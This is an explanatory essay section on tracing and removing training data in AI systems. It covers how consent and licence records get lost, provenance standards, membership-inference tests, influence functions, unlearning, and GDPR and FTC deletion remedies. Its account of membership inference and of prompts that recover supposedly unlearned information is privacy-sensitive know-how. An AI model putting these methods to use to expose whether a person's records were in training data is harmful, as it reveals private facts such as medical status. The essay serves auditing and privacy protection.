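A provenance record can describe an item, a dataset or a model. *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports* (2026) records each item's origin in its identifier. The identifier 9899453_1_1, for example, refers to the first figure from article PMC9899453, so anyone can look up the article. A dataset's record names the collections it came from. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019), for instance, states that all its images come from MIMIC-CXR.

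A model's record should list its training datasets and any earlier model it builds on. Even developers who share their models openly rarely do this. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that training datasets were named for only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face. A dataset's name also reveals little about any one photograph in it unless the dataset's makers kept records for each item.

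### Where the photograph loses its record

If a journal prints the child's photograph with a note about the parents' consent, and a reader uploads the picture to Kaggle, a platform for sharing datasets, the note stays behind in the article. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) describes a stroke prediction model that researchers trained on Kaggle images. Many of the people in the images had Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial paralysis, and some of the pictures came from a journal article. *Scientific Reports* retracted the study in June 2026 because nobody could verify the dataset "through its original source", and withdrew the study's content to protect the people shown. Other researchers have continued to use the images, in at least two papers published in 2026.

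Later users often rely on the label attached to a copy as if it were the original record of the data's source. *Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs* used a derivative copy of an X-ray dataset on Kaggle, and states that the study needed neither ethics approval nor consent because the images were public and de-identified. That may well be correct, but it depends on whether the original uploader had permission to publish the images and was right that they were de-identified.

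Extraction removes more of the record. Hospitals usually store scans in a format called DICOM, whose header can include the patient's number, the date and the hospital's name. Converting a scan to JPEG normally drops this header, which helps privacy but also removes the number the hospital would need to find the consent form. Pseudonymising the scan avoids this, as long as the hospital keeps the key. Text extraction can cause a similar loss by keeping a case report but cutting the footer with the terms of the patient's consent.

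Removing duplicates can discard the copy with the better record of its source. If a crawler finds the child's photograph in the journal, on Kaggle and in a lecturer's slides, the deduplication software may keep the Kaggle copy and delete the one with the consent note. The developer could avoid losing track of that source by saving the addresses of all three copies before deleting two of them.

Comparing images afterwards cannot fully restore a lost record of their source. In *Dataset Collections*, Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026) gathered 564,885 three-dimensional medical images from 1,034 public datasets and found at least 118,487 pairs of duplicates. Their main method gives each scan a code by shrinking it to a grid of 4,096 cells and marking whether each cell is brighter or darker than the scan's median, so that similar scans get similar codes. Of the 1,000 flagged pairs the researchers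 checked, 989 were duplicates, but so were 974 of the 4,000 unflagged pairs they checked, many of them different versions of the same scan. Even a correct match does not show which dataset had the scan first or on what terms.

Repackaging hides whole datasets inside others. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) traced the sources of 83 popular text datasets on Hugging Face by using language models to read their documentation, with people checking the uncertain cases. The resulting family tree had 430 datasets and 971 links. The training dataset Caco-1.3M contained 38% of the questions in the mathematics test Omni-Math. Its makers had unknowingly inherited them from other datasets. Test questions in training data inflate a model's score, so developers have a strong reason to keep them out. If they still miss them, they are even more likely to overlook a limit on a patient's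 consent. The family tree is probably incomplete, because the method can find only documented sources.

Translation and paraphrase remove the wording that links a text to its source. If someone translates the child's case report from Polish into English, a search for the Polish wording will not find the translation, though it still describes the child's illness. The link is kept only if the translator, or whoever ran the translation software, notes the source.

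The record for synthetic data often goes back only as far as the model that produced them. A developer might train an image generator on the child's photograph and use it to make a thousand artificial pictures of the same condition. To find out whose photographs were used, a later user would need to know exactly which version of the generator made the pictures and what it was trained on. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, found that the documentation for 15% of synthetic text datasets named "ChatGPT" without a version.

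In distillation, one model is trained on another's outputs. Suppose the first model was trained on a child's photograph, and its answers about skin conditions depend partly on that image. The second model's developer can still truthfully say that it never had the photograph. It can name the first model, but only the first model's developer can say what that model was trained on.

### The Data Provenance Initiative's licence audit

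Licences are the easiest part of the record to check on a large scale because dataset platforms have a field for them. Longpre, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, audited 44 popular collections of fine-tuning text, which together contain 1,858 datasets. The initiative is a group of volunteer researchers and legal experts. For each dataset, they took these steps:

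1. They collected every licence listed on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a site that linked research papers to their data, as well as in the paper itself.
2. They looked for a licence that the authors had given to the data, as opposed to the accompanying code.
3. They noted whether it allowed commercial use, required credit, and required adapted versions to carry the same licence. If several licences applied, they used the strictest terms.

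| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence listed | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Listing more permissive than the audit's finding | 29% | 27% | 16% |

The audit reduced the share of datasets without a licence to 31%, so most of the missing licences did exist somewhere. The two rows of the table overlap because the researchers counted a missing licence as more permissive than a non-commercial one. They classified 432 datasets as limited to non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face wrongly listed 122 of these as open to commercial use and gave no licence for another 217. Contributors had often mistaken a project's code licence for its data licence.

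Some of these errors are debatable. The researchers classed OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence, but those terms may not bind someone who got the text from a third party. The audit is also three years old and covers only text for fine-tuning.

The initiative's later work, by Longpre, Singh and colleagues, covered 3,916 datasets, including 95 of speech and 104 of video. It compared each dataset's licence with the terms of the sources behind it. The two were inconsistent for 79% of the text (measured in tokens), 55% of the hours of speech and 65% of the hours of video. About 70% of the speech and video came from YouTube, whose terms prohibit outsiders from crawling it even if the uploader chose a permissive licence for the video. A developer who reads only the dataset's licence would not learn of that restriction.

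### Licences that change along the way

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced licences through 232,270 chains, each linking a dataset and a model on Hugging Face to an application on GitHub. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. When a model with a clear licence had been trained on a dataset without one, the dataset was usually one of a small number, such as the image collection ImageNet-1K. The makers of those few datasets could repair a large part of the record by clarifying their terms.

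The widely used language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has a licence that allows almost any use. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence, and three require adapted versions to keep the same terms. Developers have built the model into 1,656 applications, but they can't learn about the datasets' licensing from the model's licence.

Permissive licences lasted from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while every type of licence with stronger conditions lasted in under 7%. The difference overstates how carefully people pass on permissive terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of similar chains, found that 91% of the applications' licences were permissive, so an application's licence will usually match a permissive dataset's by coincidence. A changed licence is not necessarily a breach, because courts have not settled whether a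 model must carry the licence of its training data. The chains include only models whose developers declared their training data.

Still, a wrong label can be expensive. Books3, a collection of pirated books, circulated under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, though its compiler had no right to grant that permission. In a lawsuit against Anthropic, a US court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

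### Photographs that never had a valid consent

A record can also be defective from the start. *Pediatric Clinical Images Without Consent* (Bujek, 2026) describes a medical professional who discovered in 2023 that teaching materials contained photographs of him as a child, taken during his treatment in Poland. The materials showed children aged about 3 to 17, some with their faces and intimate parts of their bodies visible. Bujek found no evidence of consent to publication in any of the materials, which included more than 40 editions and reprints of textbooks, as well as e-books and downloadable slides.

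The pictures could spread without anyone falsifying anything. Publishers may rely on an author's assurance that the patient agreed, and then on the previous edition when they print the next. Each respectable publisher or library that adds its name makes a photograph look better documented. A developer that downloaded it from a university's website could correctly record the web address, date and university and still not know that consent was missing.

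In August 2025 Poland's Patient Rights Ombudsman confirmed continuing violations, but the material was still in university libraries and online repositories in 2026. Bujek argues that web scraping and the digitisation of old textbooks could bring such pictures into AI training, but does not show that this happened to these ones. A single case cannot show how common the problem is. But this one came to light only because the man recognised himself and had the expertise to investigate, so there are probably others that nobody has noticed.

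Bujek recommends that hospitals ask for consent to publication separately from consent to treatment, and that publishers check it again before each new edition. A second check might have stopped these photographs long before they reached 40 editions. Old pictures may have no surviving consent form, and a publisher that withdrew them all would lose some useful images of rare diseases, but that loss seems acceptable when a child is recognisable.

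### Standards and credentials

| Remedy | What it records | Who must cooperate | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing and intended uses, in prose | The curator | Well known, but uneven |
| Data & Trust Alliance standard | A dataset's source, history and permitted uses, in fixed fields | Companies that supply and receive data | Developed by 19 companies; little visible use in public datasets |
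| Croissant | A dataset's licence, files and variables, in a form software can read | The uploader and the platform | Hundreds of thousands of datasets |
| C2PA content credentials | Who or what made a file, and how it was edited, with a digital signature | Makers of cameras and software, and every site that handles the file | Some cameras, editing programs and image generators |
| Commitment to a training set | The exact contents of the set, as a fingerprint | The model developer | Mainly research |

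Datasheets can explain a complicated history, such as why a hospital left some patients out, but people have to write and read them. A developer who combines 500 datasets will probably not read every datasheet, and many curators don't document much. *VIDS* (2026) scored four well-known medical image datasets for provenance against a standard it proposes, and they averaged 8% of the possible points. The low score partly reflects requirements that did not exist when curators released the datasets.

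The Data & Trust Alliance, whose members include IBM, Mastercard and Pfizer, designed its standard for data that companies exchange. The standard has a field for the location of the consent documents, which is more useful than a box marked "consent obtained" because a buyer can ask to see the documents. This works between a hospital and a company that have a contract, but not for a photograph from the open web, because the uploader has no obligation to the developer.

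Croissant metadata has spread widely because *BioimageAIpub* (2025) and other tools can use it through Hugging Face, and because platforms generate much of it automatically. Automatic generation also limits its value as evidence, because if an uploader left the licence blank or copied the wrong one, the metadata will contain the same omission or error. Kirchhoff and colleagues propose a small addition for medical collections, called MAP, which lists the source datasets, known overlaps and decisions about duplicates. If curators filled it in, MAP would preserve much of the information that repackaging now loses.

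Content credentials come from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft and other companies formed. A camera or program signs a statement about the file, and later programs can add records of their edits, so anyone can detect tampering. But a screenshot or a website that strips metadata can remove the whole statement, and the picture then looks like the many that never had credentials. Credentials describe single files, so a curator still needs a separate record for the dataset.

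A cryptographic commitment lets a developer fix the contents of a training set without publishing them. Software computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each document, then keeps combining the hashes in pairs until one is left. The developer publishes this final hash before training, and any later change to a document would produce a different one. To prove that a particular document was in a set of a billion, the developer reveals that document's hash and about 30 others, from which anyone can recompute the final hash.

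The proof covers only an exact file. As Kirchhoff and colleagues point out, even a small change in compression or metadata produces a different hash, so a developer could truthfully report that the journal's copy of the child's photograph was absent while training on Kaggle's. A commitment also doesn't prove that the model was trained on that set and nothing else. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed that developers give a trusted inspector the data, the code and saved intermediate versions of the model, so that the inspector can repeat parts of the training. This provides much stronger evidence, but the developer has to open its most valuable files to an outsider. Legally required summaries disclose far less, and people without access to either have to rely on statistical tests of the finished model.

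The most serious objection to all these remedies is that documentation is unreliable if its first entry is false. A digital signature can prove that a hospital wrote "parents agreed" in 2019 and that nobody has altered the entry since, but it can't prove that the parents agreed. If they didn't, a complete, signed record may do more harm than a blank one, because a developer has less reason to doubt it.

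Records are worth keeping even though the first entry may be false, and that entry should be checked. Most of the losses described in this section happen to entries that were once correct, and a signed entry at least identifies who should answer for a false one. Curators should also be able to enter "unknown" without the platform rejecting the upload. Otherwise, someone who can't find the consent form may pick the most likely answer from a menu, and the next developer will take that guess for a fact.

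## Testing a trained model for a source, and removing it

If a developer kept no record of its sources, or refuses to share one, people who suspect their data was used to train a model have to look for evidence in the model itself. They may want to know whether the developer trained on a particular item, whether that item shaped a particular answer, or whether the developer can still remove its effect. Each question needs its own methods. A poem in the training data may have no noticeable effect on anything the model writes, and a developer may be unable to remove the effect of a novel it admits using.

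### Searching an open corpus

The simplest check is to search the training data, if the developer has published them. The Allen Institute for AI offers this for its own models through a tool that Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe in *OLMoTrace*. When a user asks where an answer might have come from, the software takes five steps:

1. It finds the passages in the answer that appear word for word in the training data, and makes each match as long as possible.
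2. It keeps the passages that are long or contain rare words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each passage.
4. It merges passages that overlap, and combines excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their wording fits the whole conversation.

The tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds. It is this fast because the institute sorted every position in the corpus in advance, alphabetically by the text that starts there, so the software can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary.

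A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from that document. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer. The search also misses anything reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in code broke long matches into short ones that many files share, so the true source no longer ranked first.

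OpenAI or Google could build the same tool for their own models, but outsiders can't, because they don't have the data.

### Membership inference

An outsider without access to a model's training data can try membership inference, which tests whether a given example was in that data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) developed an influential version in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* and tested it on hospital discharge records, among other data. Membership alone can reveal private information. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a man's record was in the training data learns that he has HIV.

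For language models, the test relies on the fact that training on a text usually raises the probability the model gives to that text. But a high probability proves little by itself, because it also depends on how predictable the text is. Better tests therefore compare the target model with a reference model that did not train on the text x:

score(x) = log p_target(x) − log p_reference(x)

A high score means that the text is more probable under the target model than its difficulty would suggest. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, extends this to many reference models. The tester trains some with the text and some without it, then calculates which group the target model's result fits better. LiRA requires token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and enough computing power to train the reference models.

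### Why early results misled

Early tests on language models seemed to work well. Researchers rarely knew exactly what a model's developer had trained on, so they often treated old web pages as members of the training set and pages written after training as non-members. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, compared Wikipedia text from before 2017 with text from after 2023.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) note in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that studies of this kind reported an AUC of around 0.8. The AUC is the probability that a test scores a random member higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

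But the two groups differed in date as well as membership. One non-member in the benchmark describes a referendum held on 6 February 2023, so a reader can tell without using the model that the page is too new to have been in the training data. In 2024 Debeshee Das and colleagues showed that simple classifiers with no access to the model could beat the best published tests on such benchmarks. Much of the tests' apparent success therefore came from differences in topic and wording between the groups.

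Hayes and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing members and non-members at random from the same web text. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to one billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each main test. LiRA did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions and was 0.55 for the largest model. The AUC rose when a model trained on the same text more than once. In one small model, two passes over half the data gave an AUC of 0.74, while one pass over all the data gave 0.62.

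The researchers also tried to extract the texts that scored highest. Of the top 1,000, 713 were members, but even the easiest member would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence. A model can therefore show a statistical trace of a text even when extracting that text is impractical.

Newer work reaches similar conclusions with models whose training data are public. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 tests on models with up to 32 billion parameters. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. The best tests had an average AUC of 0.68. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other text, and results barely improved from 13 billion to 32 billion parameters. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, so an uncontrolled comparison can be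 badly misleading.

### What one document leaves behind

The most direct measurement comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, a model from the Allen Institute, but replaced a small part of the data with documents of their own. They had 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. Their reference was the institute's original model, which saw the same data in the same order apart from the replacements, and is a better reference than any outsider testing a commercial model will have.

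For text the model had not seen before, the inserted document's probability rose more than its partner's in 85% of pairs, so a single exposure has a measurable effect. But the effect was small compared with the differences between documents, and a test with a 1% false-alarm rate detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents.

Repetition made detection much easier. Among scientific papers, the share detected at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight. These figures are rough because the researchers had only about 100 pairs for each number of copies. Short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange were also easier to detect, and the test caught 52% of them after one exposure when it used a threshold set for those posts.

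Part of the trace a document leaves in a model fades as training continues. For documents inserted in about the first sixth of the run, at most 21% of the initial effect remained at the end. But later fine-tuning preserved 89% of the average effect that had survived midtraining. A test that finds no trace is therefore weak evidence that a developer never used a document.

### Testing a whole collection

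A newspaper that suspects a developer of using its archive can combine the weak evidence from many articles. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A tester who retrained the model from its published recipe would need 14 pairs, and one with only an earlier published version of the model would need 87.

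These numbers assume that each document has a suitable partner. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had not inserted into the training data also became more probable, because the model had trained on similar papers. This increase was nearly twice the extra effect of inserting a particular paper. If a newspaper compares its articles with blog posts, it may learn only that the developer trained on some newspaper. Testing more articles doesn't help, because the same error affects them all.

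Some researchers compare a published article with its unpublished drafts, which have the same author and topic. But *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) points out that other sites quote and discuss an article once it is published. A model trained on those sites may give the published version a higher probability than the draft, even if the developer never used the article itself.

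### Why most flagged records can be false alarms

Suppose a photo agency has 100,000 captions and a developer used 1,000 of them. The agency runs a test that catches 5% of the captions the developer used and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Not used | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,040 | 98,960 | 100,000 |

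Only 50 of the 1,040 flagged captions, or about 5%, were in the training data. The test is five times as likely to flag a caption that the developer used, but there are 99 times as many captions that it did not use. In general, if a share π of the candidates were in the training data, the share of flagged items that really were is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR is the share of used items that the test catches and FPR is its false alarm rate. If the developer had used half the captions, about 83% of the flagged ones would be correct.

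In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop in models trained on images and purchase records. LiRA's positive results became much less reliable when members were rare and the tester could not tune the threshold on the target model's own data. The records it flagged at very low false alarm rates also changed considerably from one training run to the next, which is a problem for anyone using the test to identify particular people in a dataset.

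### Membership tests in court

A positive result from a test like the one in the example multiplies the odds that the developer used the book by five, so the conclusion depends on the other evidence. In a US civil case, a plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely than not, so the other evidence would have to put the probability at about 17% or more for a positive result to meet that standard. If a lawyer tells a jury that the test has a 1% false alarm rate, the jury might conclude that there is a 99% chance that the developer used the book, and the table shows why that is wrong.

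Zhang and colleagues' more basic objection is that nobody knows the false alarm rate for a commercial model. To measure it, someone would have to train the same model repeatedly without the book, and only the developer has the data and the method. They conclude that ordinary membership tests can't provide convincing proof. This seems right for a single document in a closed model. The objection is weaker if a court orders the developer to supply a close reference model and suitable comparison documents, although the court could then ask for the training data instead.

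*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues that standard tests don't distinguish training on an exact record from training on similar content, so a positive result can't prove that a model was trained on a particular record. For example, a photographer's picture may test positive because the developer trained on a slightly different copy from a news agency that had licensed it. The distinction matters less to the person in the picture, who may object to the use of either copy.

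Documents and testimony have been more useful than membership tests so far. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) notes that in the 2025 ruling on Anthropic's use of books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model. A membership test could still help a plaintiff persuade a judge to order a search of the developer's files.

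### Markers planted in advance

People who have not yet published their work can prepare a much better test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news site add a random nine-digit number to each article. If the site later suspects a developer of training on an article, it ranks all the possible numbers by the probability the model gives them. If the model never trained on the marked article, the site's number should be no more likely to rank high than any other.

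The site can therefore calculate the false alarm rate without retraining a model. If it chose the number at random from a set X, the chance that the number ranks among the top k by luck is at most k/|X|. There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so if the site decides beforehand to accept only the top 1,000, the false alarm rate is at most one in a million. The site should also deposit the number with someone independent, so nobody can accuse it of picking a convenient one afterwards.

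A test with a low false alarm rate may still miss a source that was used. A number that occurs once may leave too weak a trace, and cleaning software may delete it. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes more elaborate text markers called SIGIL. With a model of seven billion parameters and an injection rate of 10%, they had a detection rate of 73.4% at a false alarm rate of 1%. A positive test at those rates multiplies the odds that the source was used by about 73, which counts as strong evidence in forensic statistics. But if only 1% of candidates had been in the training data, a positive test would raise the probability from 1% to about 43%.

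Copies of a marked article also carry the marker, so the developer may have obtained the article from a pirate site that reposted it rather than from the original publisher. Zhang and colleagues accept one other kind of proof, the extraction of a long passage, because a model is very unlikely to produce one by chance. Of these methods, only extraction can help people whose work is already online and unmarked, but it works only if the model has memorised the text.

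### Influence functions

To find out which examples shaped an answer, one could train the model again without each example in turn and see what changes. That would take billions of training runs. Influence functions, the best-known method of training data attribution, estimate the result without retraining. Let f be the log-probability of the answer, N the number of training examples, and θ̂ the model's parameters. Let θ̂₋ᵢ be the parameters the developer would have obtained without example i. The influence of that example is then approximately

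f(θ̂) − f(θ̂₋ᵢ) ≈ −(1/N) · ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss, or error, on example i. Its gradient ∇ℓᵢ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the minus sign is there because training on the example pushes the parameters the opposite way. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves in each direction. Its inverse makes the estimated push larger in directions where the other examples constrain the parameters less. Multiplying by ∇f gives the resulting change in the answer's probability. A positive result means that the example made the answer more likely.

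For a model with a billion parameters, H has a billion rows and a billion columns, or 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need a gradient for every training example they want to compare. Liu and colleagues consider the method intractable for training sets of trillions of tokens, which is why OLMoTrace uses text search.

The formula also assumes that training has found a single best set of parameters. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that this is not true of neural networks. For them, influence functions approximate how the parameters would respond if they also had to stay close to the trained model. This can differ from the result of retraining from scratch.

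Researchers have nevertheless applied approximations to fairly large models. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic studied models with up to 52 billion parameters, though they searched only part of the training data for each answer. Tyler Chang and colleagues later applied a faster method to an eight-billion-parameter model and a corpus of 160 billion tokens, which is still a small fraction of what current models train on.

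The estimates are often useful but hard to rely on. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation on pretraining data, found that high-influence examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property the researchers were looking for. The results varied with model size, the property and the approximation. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting examples.

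### Why influence and verbatim origin differ

Suppose a model states that the Space Needle in Seattle opened for the 1962 World's Fair. Thousands of pages contain this fact, some in the same words. A text search will find those pages, but the influence of each may be close to zero, because without it the model would still have learned the fact from the others. A page about the Eiffel Tower, which was built for another world's fair, may have helped the model form the sentence without containing any of it.

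Chang and colleagues found in their experiments that ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while their influence method was better at finding examples that affected the model's prediction. So an author who claims a chatbot copied a paragraph needs text search, and a researcher who wants to know why a model gives bad medical advice needs an estimate of influence.

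Current influence scores don't seem good enough to use for paying authors, as some people hope to do. If 1,000 authors explain the same fact, each could receive almost nothing, although the model could not have learned it without at least some of them. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports their claim. Developers would have a reason to choose a method that lowers payments, and authors one that raises them. Any payment scheme should therefore set its method before anyone sees the scores.

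### Four ways to remove data

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), the changed model should ideally be indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the remaining data, and should keep its other abilities.

| Method | What the developer does | What can remain | Cost |
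|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains a new model without the data | Copies and paraphrases the developer missed | Very high for a large model |
| Separable shards | Retrains or drops only the part that used the data | The same, in other parts | Lower, but the developer must plan for it |
| Approximate unlearning | Adjusts the existing parameters | Information that other prompts or further training can recover | Fairly low |
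| Output filter | Blocks certain answers | Everything in the parameters | Low |

The most certain way to remove data from a model is to retrain the model without it. A developer will not repeat a run that cost many millions of dollars because one person asks, but it can collect requests and leave all that data out of its next model. Retraining is affordable when the data was used only in fine-tuning. A hospital that fine-tuned a general model on its patients' notes can go back to the general model and repeat the short fine-tuning step without the notes of a patient who objects.

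In 2019, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the training data into shards, say 20, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' predictions. If someone withdraws a record, the developer has to retrain only one of the 20 models. The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate, because 20 requests spread at random would affect about 13 shards. Each model also learns from less data, which usually makes it less accurate.

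The Allen Institute's FlexOlmo, from 2025, adapts the idea to language models. Organisations train separate modules on their own data, and the developer can later switch a module off. This works well for a publisher that wants to withdraw its whole archive, but not for one person whose details appear in many modules.

### Whether unlearned content returns

Approximate unlearning is the only method that removes data from an existing large model's parameters without rebuilding any part of the model. A common technique reverses the training step for the unwanted text, making the model less likely to produce it, while continuing ordinary training on other text to preserve the model's abilities. This can work very well on the questions the developer tests.

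*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews studies that rephrased a question, translated it or added a prompt designed to get around safeguards. These studies consistently found that models still leaked information they had been trained to forget. Often the training seems to have suppressed the models' usual way of retrieving the information but left much of the information in place.

Further training can bring removed knowledge back. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that retraining restored suppressed knowledge, but not to the models' original level. Retraining may also teach some of the answers anew, so such a test has to distinguish recovered knowledge from newly learned knowledge. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found recovery without any new training. They stored the parameters of unlearned models with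 less numerical precision, a standard way to reduce the computing resources models need. With unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's usefulness, models retained on average 21% of the unwanted knowledge before this change and 83% after it.

Later deletion requests can also partly undo earlier ones. In experiments in *CATA* (2026), a model's accuracy on an unlearned category dropped as intended, then partly recovered as the researchers removed other categories. A company that handles erasure requests one at a time would therefore have to retest all earlier deletions after each new one.

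An output filter can stop a chatbot from printing a known phone number within hours of a complaint, which may be what the person most urgently wants, but it doesn't change what the model has learned. A filter that looks for exact words misses paraphrases, and one that blocks a name affects everyone who shares it. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer, and OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Anyone who can download the model can also run it without the filter.

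### Erasure requests under the GDPR

Europeans can ask a company to erase their personal data under Article 17 of the GDPR. The right applies if, for example, they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal ground for processing the data, if they successfully object to processing based on legitimate interest, or if the company processed the data unlawfully. Exceptions include freedom of expression and research that erasure would seriously impair. The company normally has a month to respond.

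The right to erasure is fairly simple to apply to a training dataset if the company can find the person's data. An anonymous model contains no personal data to erase. If the model isn't anonymous, the right can in principle extend to its parameters, but the law doesn't say how a developer should remove one person's data from them or prove that it has done so.

In 2024, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and could not block it without also blocking other information about the person. A filter may be a reasonable remedy for a private individual who wants the chatbot to stop mentioning them, but it is a poor one for someone who wants accurate information to stay available.

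Since January 2025, California's privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. This makes it harder for a company to argue that its duties apply only to the dataset, but the law still exempts publicly available information, which includes much web data.

### Models built on unlawfully processed data

If a developer broke the GDPR when it trained a model, the consequences for later use depend on who uses it and what it contains. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 considers three situations:

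- **The same developer uses a model that contains personal data.** Regulators decide case by case whether the earlier breach also makes the later use unlawful. If the developer relies on legitimate interest, the breach counts in the balancing test.
- **Another company uses a model that contains personal data.** That company should make an appropriate check of whether the developer trained it lawfully, for instance by looking for a regulator's or court's finding of a breach.
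- **The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it.** The earlier breach should not affect the lawfulness of its later operation.

The last rule gives developers a good reason to remove personal data from their models. It also lets a company keep the commercial benefit of unlawful training if it can show that the model no longer contains personal data. Regulators can still punish the original breach. The EDPB says they can order a developer to erase the unlawfully processed data or, if that is not possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself.

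Proportionality matters because the unlawfully used data may be a tiny part of the training set. Deleting a face recognition model built almost entirely from unlawfully obtained photographs seems fair. Deleting a general-purpose model used by millions because its developer failed to remove one leaked medical record would harm many people and do little more for the patient than a good filter would. The EDPB leaves the difficult cases between these to national regulators.

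### US orders to delete models

The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, has gone further in practice. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, which had obtained Facebook users' data by deception, required the company to delete algorithms derived even partly from that data. The law firm Mintz (2024) describes how the FTC then extended this remedy to face recognition.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had switched on face recognition by default while telling users they had to activate it, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The company had also used faces from users' photos to develop recognition technology. In January 2021 it agreed to delete the photos and any models it had developed with improperly obtained data. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* notes that the company neither admitted nor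 denied the allegations. It had 90 days to destroy the models, and reported a year later that it had done so.

The next important case concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight that belonged to WW, formerly Weight Watchers. The government accused the companies of collecting children's data without their parents' consent. In 2022 they agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from them. CyberScoop reported that a 2023 settlement also required Ring, Amazon's camera company, to delete algorithms based on videos its staff had unlawfully viewed. CyberScoop counted five such cases since 2019.

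The case for such orders is that deleting only the data leaves the company with most of what it gained. Once a face recognition model works, its developer may hardly need the photographs. The case against them is that they can destroy a lot of legitimate work along with a small amount of unlawful data. They also depend on the company's honesty, since a regulator can't easily tell whether an engineer kept a copy of the old model or used it to train a new one.

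The FTC now seems less willing to order deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had given an outside company the photographs and other personal data of millions of users, contrary to its privacy promises. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids the two companies from misrepresenting how they handle data, but does not require anyone to delete data or models. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that, on the day of the settlement, an FTC commissioner called deletion one of the "more extreme measures".

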